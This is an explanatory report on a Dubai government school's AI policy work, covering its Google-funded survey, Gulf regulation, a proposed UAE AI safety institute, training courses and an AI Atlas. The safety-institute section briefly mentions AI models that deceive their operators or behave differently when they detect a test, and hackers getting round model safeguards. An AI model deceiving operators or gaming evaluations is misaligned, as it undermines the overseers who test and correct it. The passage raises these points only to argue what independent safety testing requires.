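Funding can also affect a study's questions and its choice of respondents. This survey covered companies' views on the benefits and burdens of regulation, but not the views of the people whose data the companies use or whose loan applications their software assesses. Small firms are a sensible group to study, and the school may have chosen them without prompting. Their answers still can't settle how strict the rules should be, because companies bear the cost of compliance while much of the benefit goes to other people.

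Google also helped the research reach regulators by inviting officials from the region to a 2025 event on AI and digital policy at its London offices, where Salem and Alkhoudi presented their work. Google's *Powering Responsible AI Policy Across MENA* (2025) summarises their message as a call for regional alignment, interoperability and ethical safeguards. Rules that work across borders would benefit multinationals operating in all ten countries as well as a start-up in Amman.

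### Launch and reception

The school launched *Bridging the AI Divide* in December 2025 at the second UN Arab Public Administration Forum, which it hosted in Dubai with the United Nations Economic and Social Commission for Western Asia (ESCWA). The school followed the report with a policy roadmap in February 2026.

Rasha El Hallak, who handles Google's government affairs in the UAE, called the research "a truly valuable look" at the region's AI start-ups. She had used the same words about the UAE report in April.

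Press coverage stayed close to the school's announcements. Al Jundi's *MBRSG, Google.org release landmark report on bridging Arab world's AI divide* reported that 69% of firms were optimistic about the growth of AI in their markets, but that figure was a rating of present conditions. On a separate question about the next five years, more than two-thirds of firms gave answers on the optimistic half of the scale, so the magazine was right that most firms were optimistic but cited the wrong figure.

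The claim about start-ups per head also became the headline of Al Jundi's *UAE Leads MENA Region in AI Startup Activity Per Capita*. In *Is Dubai the Future of AI in the Middle East?*, Mokshita P. called the UAE's share of responses "a strong signal" of its lead. The business site HiDubai carried Mayyeri's *MBRSG Releases New Report Showing UAE AI SMEs Lead MENA Innovation Drive*, a shorter report from the state-run Emirates News Agency. Mayyeri repeated that UAE firms were ahead of their neighbours. None of these articles mentioned that firms had volunteered for the survey or discussed what Google's funding might mean for a study of regulation.

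Neither report has drawn much independent discussion, at least in English. Outside researchers appear not to have cited or criticised the results, though officials who heard them in Dubai or London may have used them without saying so publicly.

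## Proposals for regulation, safety and training, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026 the school increasingly advised governments on AI as well as studying it. Its researchers called for firmer rules and a UAE body to test AI for safety, and the school began offering free training to officials across the region. Much of this work comes from its Centre for Future of Government. Earlier surveys had found that small firms wanted clearer rules and that many Dubai employees had no training in the AI they were using, and some of the work addresses those needs.

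### Principles without enforcement

The most detailed argument about regulation comes from *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025), an academic article that compares the national AI strategies of the six Gulf states. Melodena Stephens works at the school and her co-authors work at institutions in Kuwait and Bahrain, so the recommendations are the researchers' own and not school policy.

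The researchers read the six strategies, which date from 2018 to 2024, alongside data laws, official statements and press reports. They drew up a list of themes in advance and marked where each one appeared. Two of them coded the whole set, and their agreement came to 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts matches two people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

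If the coders would have agreed half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.78 means they agreed on 89% of their decisions. That is a good result, but it only shows that two people read the documents in much the same way.

The article's main finding is that the six Gulf states rely on "soft regulation", meaning non-binding strategies and ethical principles. None had a comprehensive AI law by January 2025, when the study's coverage ends. In 2024 they issued four AI strategies or guidelines but added only one AI-related provision to their laws. All six took part in UNESCO's non-binding recommendation on AI ethics, but none joined the Council of Europe's binding treaty.

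The strategies also differ over which principles to include. The table gives the six most common.

| Principle | Strategies that mention it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | 6 | none |
| Accountability | 5 | Oman |
| Transparency | 5 | Qatar |
| Fairness | 4 | Kuwait, Qatar |
| Human oversight | 3 | Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar |
| Robustness and safety | 3 | Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Qatar |

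A country may cover a missing principle in another document. Mentioning a principle also commits a government to very little, which is the main concern of Albous and colleagues. They warn of "ethicswashing", where a state or company announces principles but does not enforce them. They contrast the Gulf approach with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and sets legal duties for the riskier ones. The Act has specific requirements against discrimination, for example, while the Gulf strategies give general guidance on fairness.

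Most of the existing binding rules are about personal data, and their scope varies. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own regulations, has had rules since September 2023 on how AI and other autonomous systems use personal data. Kuwait's 2024 regulation applies only to telecommunications and IT providers and excludes the government's own data.

Albous and colleagues recommend stronger legal mechanisms, and data laws that cover every sector, including government. They want civil society groups and small firms to have a larger role in policymaking. They also suggest a shared Gulf hub for research and infrastructure, so that the six states don't each pay for the same thing. Finally, they suggest closer alignment with international standards to help firms work across borders.

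The article accepts that soft rules help governments and firms adopt AI quickly, but argues that they leave ethical promises hard to enforce. Its case for enforcement is sensible, though the documents cannot prove it. Testing either claim would require evidence of what companies and ministries did after the strategies were published. Albous and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss informal practice and does not measure long-term effects.

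They also treat a strong data law as a sign that a government wants to involve outsiders in policy. This inference is doubtful because a state can protect its citizens' data from companies without consulting those citizens on policy.

The article's country comparisons call for some caution. It counts a Bahraini strategy among the six but elsewhere says Bahrain lacks a comprehensive one. Its country profiles list shortcomings for every state except the UAE. Readers may suspect an author at a Dubai government school of leniency toward the UAE, though the article is critical of Kuwait and Bahrain, where the other two authors work.

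### A roadmap for the region

MBRSG's *Charting AI Governance Future in the Arab Region* (2026) extends the discussion beyond the Gulf. According to the school's summary, the roadmap aims to help Arab countries operate under changing AI rules and gain more influence over future ones. The school reasons that AI governance increasingly affects both economic opportunity and "digital sovereignty", roughly a country's control over its own data and technology.

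The roadmap calls for clearer regulation, mechanisms for responsible AI, and alignment across borders. It also calls for support for infrastructure, talent, research, capital and intellectual property. These proposals closely match the complaints of the firms in the school's 2025 survey. "Responsible AI mechanisms" is the vaguest item in the summary, since it could mean either a voluntary checklist or a compulsory audit.

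Even if all 22 Arab states passed clear laws, a start-up operating in all of them could still face 22 sets of paperwork. Aligning the rules is harder than clarifying them because some governments would have to give up rules they prefer. If Albous and colleagues are right that most Gulf AI guidance is non-binding, aligning that guidance would change little for firms, and governments would do better to start with their data laws.

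A policy brief from the College of Europe (2026) warns that American and Chinese technology firms are already locking parts of the Arab region into their infrastructure and standards, and urges the EU to offer its regulatory expertise. In its account of the 2025 event where Salem and Alkhoudi addressed regulators, Google described regulators as seeking "trusted partners like Google Cloud" for infrastructure. A government that relied on Google Cloud might get good infrastructure quickly, but it would also depend more on a foreign company, which is in some tension with digital sovereignty.

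No Arab government appears to have publicly adopted the roadmap.

### The case for a UAE safety institute

*A Strategic AI Safety Imperative*, a policy brief MBRSG published in July 2025, argues for a UAE AI safety institute. Such institutes are state-backed bodies that test advanced AI systems and research their risks. The UAE's would research AI security, develop ways to verify that systems and safeguards work, and coordinate with other countries.

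According to the brief, the UAE and the United States agreed in 2025 to invest $150 billion in AI infrastructure, and the UAE gained access to advanced chips in return for binding commitments to keep American technology from reaching others. The school argues that a country hosting so much computing power has a duty to secure it, and that an institute would help the UAE meet its obligations to the United States.

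This argument supports a security agency more than a safety institute. Guarding against diversion means knowing where the chips are and who is using them. A data centre could pass every such check while running a model that helps people build weapons or deceives its operators. The brief uses "safety" and "security" as if one body would naturally handle both, but the two jobs require different staff and different tests.

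The school claims three advantages for the UAE: its record in cybersecurity, its position as a trusted partner to competing AI powers, and its huge state investments. Cybersecurity skills would help because professional hackers are good at getting round a model's safeguards, though they may know little about biology or about how a model behaves when it detects a test.

The claim about competing powers is weaker, partly because the brief undermines it. An institute that helps enforce American export conditions will struggle to look neutral to the Chinese government. The UAE has since moved closer to the United States by joining Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains. The UAE Embassy in Washington described this as reinforcing a principle the two countries share.

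State investment would give an institute money and computing power, which safety researchers often lack. The brief names MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, as vehicles for that investment. But their involvement creates a conflict of interest, because if the institute found a G42 system unsafe, it would damage a company in which the state has a large interest.

In March 2024, more than a year before the brief, Al Khatib argued in *Beyond Techwashing* that G42, which the UAE's national security adviser chairs, operates as an arm of the state. The essay also describes the UAE as playing "both sides" between the United States and China, a less flattering label than the school's "trusted partner". It reports that American intelligence agencies had warned about G42's dealings with Chinese companies. G42 denied the accusations and said it had aligned commercially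 with American partners since 2022.

Another obstacle, according to Al Khatib, is that UAE law forbids people to send government information to any organisation without a licence. Safety research depends on being able to publish bad results, so a researcher who needed permission to share a failed test could not do the job properly.

The essay is polemical and sometimes careless. It calls Sheikh Mohammed the world's first AI minister, a post that Omar Al Olama held, and appears to confuse TikTok with ToTok, a messaging app suspected of spying for the UAE. These errors do not affect its point about G42. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), a much friendlier report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also attributes the UAE's rapid progress to state coordination and sovereign capital.

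The UAE's large investment in AI raises doubts about whether it can judge the technology independently. A commercial interest does not rule this out, since Britain and the United States test AI while promoting their own AI industries, but the UAE's interest is more direct because it invests in the companies through state funds. To be independent, an institute would need the right to publish without a ministry's approval and a board with no one from MGX or G42. It should also let foreign testers repeat its work. The school's summary of the brief proposes none of these safeguards.

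Even without them, an institute could do useful work on models from companies in which the UAE has no stake. Its findings on G42's models would have little credibility abroad, but an imperfect public tester would still be better than the present arrangement, in which G42 sets its own rules. Cabral (2025), in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*, reported that the company wrote its own AI safety framework.

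### What the UAE has instead

As of early December 2026, the UAE does not appear to have set up an AI safety institute, though it has announced other bodies and policies that cover some of the same areas.

An AI and Data Authority will combine public data, AI and digital government in a single national body, according to Aldane in *UAE creates dedicated AI and data authority*. Because its job is to help the government use AI, it is a poor candidate to carry out independent testing. The UAE government's *The National Cyber Security Policy for Artificial Intelligence* sets minimum security requirements for adopting AI, including protecting algorithms and monitoring threats, but someone still has to check that organisations meet them.

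The closest match is the National AI Test and Validation Lab, which the trade press reported in May 2026. MEA Tech Watch's *UAE Establishes National AI Test and Validation Lab to Strengthen Deployment Readiness* describes a controlled environment where organisations can check a system's accuracy, compliance and readiness before deploying it widely. A hospital, for example, could test there whether a diagnostic tool works on its patients. A safety institute would usually start with the most powerful models and look for dangerous abilities, whether or not a customer had asked.

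The lab could still become important if the UAE required companies to use it. MEA Tech Watch considers such a requirement the main development to watch for, and warns that the lab may be underused if industry does not participate. Its report does not name the lab's operator or discuss whether test results will be public.

The school's own safety project, *Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness* (GRASP), maps and assesses ways of making AI safer. It could help officials find existing methods, but as a university project it has no power to make a developer hand over a model.

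### A course for 25 million people

The school has gone furthest beyond proposals in training. It is a partner in a free online course in Arabic on AI and digital transformation in government, from Oxford's Saïd Business School and UNESCO. UNESCO pays the full cost.

The self-paced course takes about 12 hours and requires no technical background. It covers data governance, law, cybersecurity, ethics, public service design and change management, with case studies for Arab officials. Those who finish receive a digital certificate from Saïd Business School, issued with UNESCO and the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government.

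The school announced the course's launch twice, in February at the World Governments Summit (MBRSG, 2026) and in November during Dubai Future Week (Al Bayan, *إدارة الذكاء الاصطناعي والتحول الرقمي باللغة العربية*, 2026). It is the Arabic version of a global course that opened in English and Spanish in November 2025. The module list in the UK National Commission for UNESCO's *Equpping policymakers for the AI-Era* begins with AI and human rights. The school's description of the Arabic version has "ethical and human considerations" instead, which may be only a difference in wording.

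Al Marri justifies the course by arguing that buying technology does not transform a government unless its staff have the skills and rules to use it responsibly. The school's survey of Dubai employees supports his argument. Twelve hours is enough to teach officials what to ask before buying an AI system, but it is less likely to produce people who can "lead institutional change initiatives", as the school promises.

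Salem hopes to reach 25 million Arab government employees across 22 countries, a target that attracted attention. Neither the school nor Al Bayan gave an enrolment figure. Reaching the target within five years would mean almost 14,000 people finishing the course every day. That is possible online, but probably only if governments make the course compulsory or tie it to promotion. The target is also hard to reconcile with the school's statement that the course is free to "accepted participants", which suggests some form of selection.

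In November Salah Khaled, the head of UNESCO's Doha office, said that the future of digital governance depends on people and called the course a strategic intervention. Tawfik Jelassi, a senior UNESCO official in Paris, had used the same wording about the global course in February, according to the UN technology platform AI for Good. UNESCO funds the programme and clearly supports it, but a statement that predates the Arabic version cannot be evidence of how well that version works. Completion figures would help show this, as would a follow-up survey of whether departments had changed how they buy or check AI.

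The school and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, are also planning courses that certify people to assess the ethics of AI systems. Al Bayan's *«محمد بن راشد للإدارة الحكومية» تطلق برامج بحثية وتدريبية بشراكات دولية* (2026) announced the courses but did not include the number of people they would train. More assessors would make outside evaluation easier to find for the small firms that have not yet tried it. Firms may not hire them, however, because most have little reason to pay for an assessment while the principles remain voluntary.

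### The AI Atlas and the centre's partners

In November 2026 the school also presented a prototype of its AI Atlas, a map of how government bodies and companies use AI. The school is developing it with researchers from Stanford University and organisations in Dubai, and a research programme of the Dubai Future Foundation supports the work. Officials will be able to sort AI projects by organisation, sector and stage of implementation. It will also include assessments of each project's ethical and developmental aspects and its actual and potential effects.

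The Atlas could fill the largest gap in the school's research, which is that nobody can check the answer when someone ticks a box to say that a department uses AI. Each entry would refer to a particular system, such as software that screens licence applications, so a researcher could ask when it started, how many applications it handles and how often staff overrule it. Recording each project's stage would also distinguish plans from working systems.

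If organisations choose which projects to submit, the Atlas will mostly list successes, much like Dubai's 2025 report on the state of its AI. Abandoned projects should stay on the map, because a record of what failed and why would be more useful to another government than another chatbot entry. Police and security agencies may want to keep their systems off it. The Atlas also needs to separate "potential" effects clearly from actual ones, or forecasts will look like results.

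The Atlas's independence is also a concern. The Dubai Future Foundation promotes AI in the same government whose projects the Atlas will assess. Al Bayan, which belongs to the government-owned Dubai Media, reported that the centre runs research programmes with Google, Microsoft and Meta on AI adoption, digital transformation and online safety. All three companies have products that an honest assessment might show performing badly.

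The centre leads UNESCO's SPARK-AI Alliance, a network of more than 50 organisations that train public officials. The United Nations Development Programme has also signed an agreement with the school on research and training in AI governance (UNDP, 2025). These partnerships give the school a way to reach officials outside the UAE, but they do not show that any ministry has changed a rule or adopted a system on the school's advice.

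A new programme will soon make it possible to check how complete the Atlas is, at least for Dubai's government. The Dubai Future Foundation launched it in October 2026 to speed up the use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The programme will assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government bodies, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). Some of these uses will never be developed, but if many go into service and the Atlas lists only a few dozen, its users will know that it omits many.
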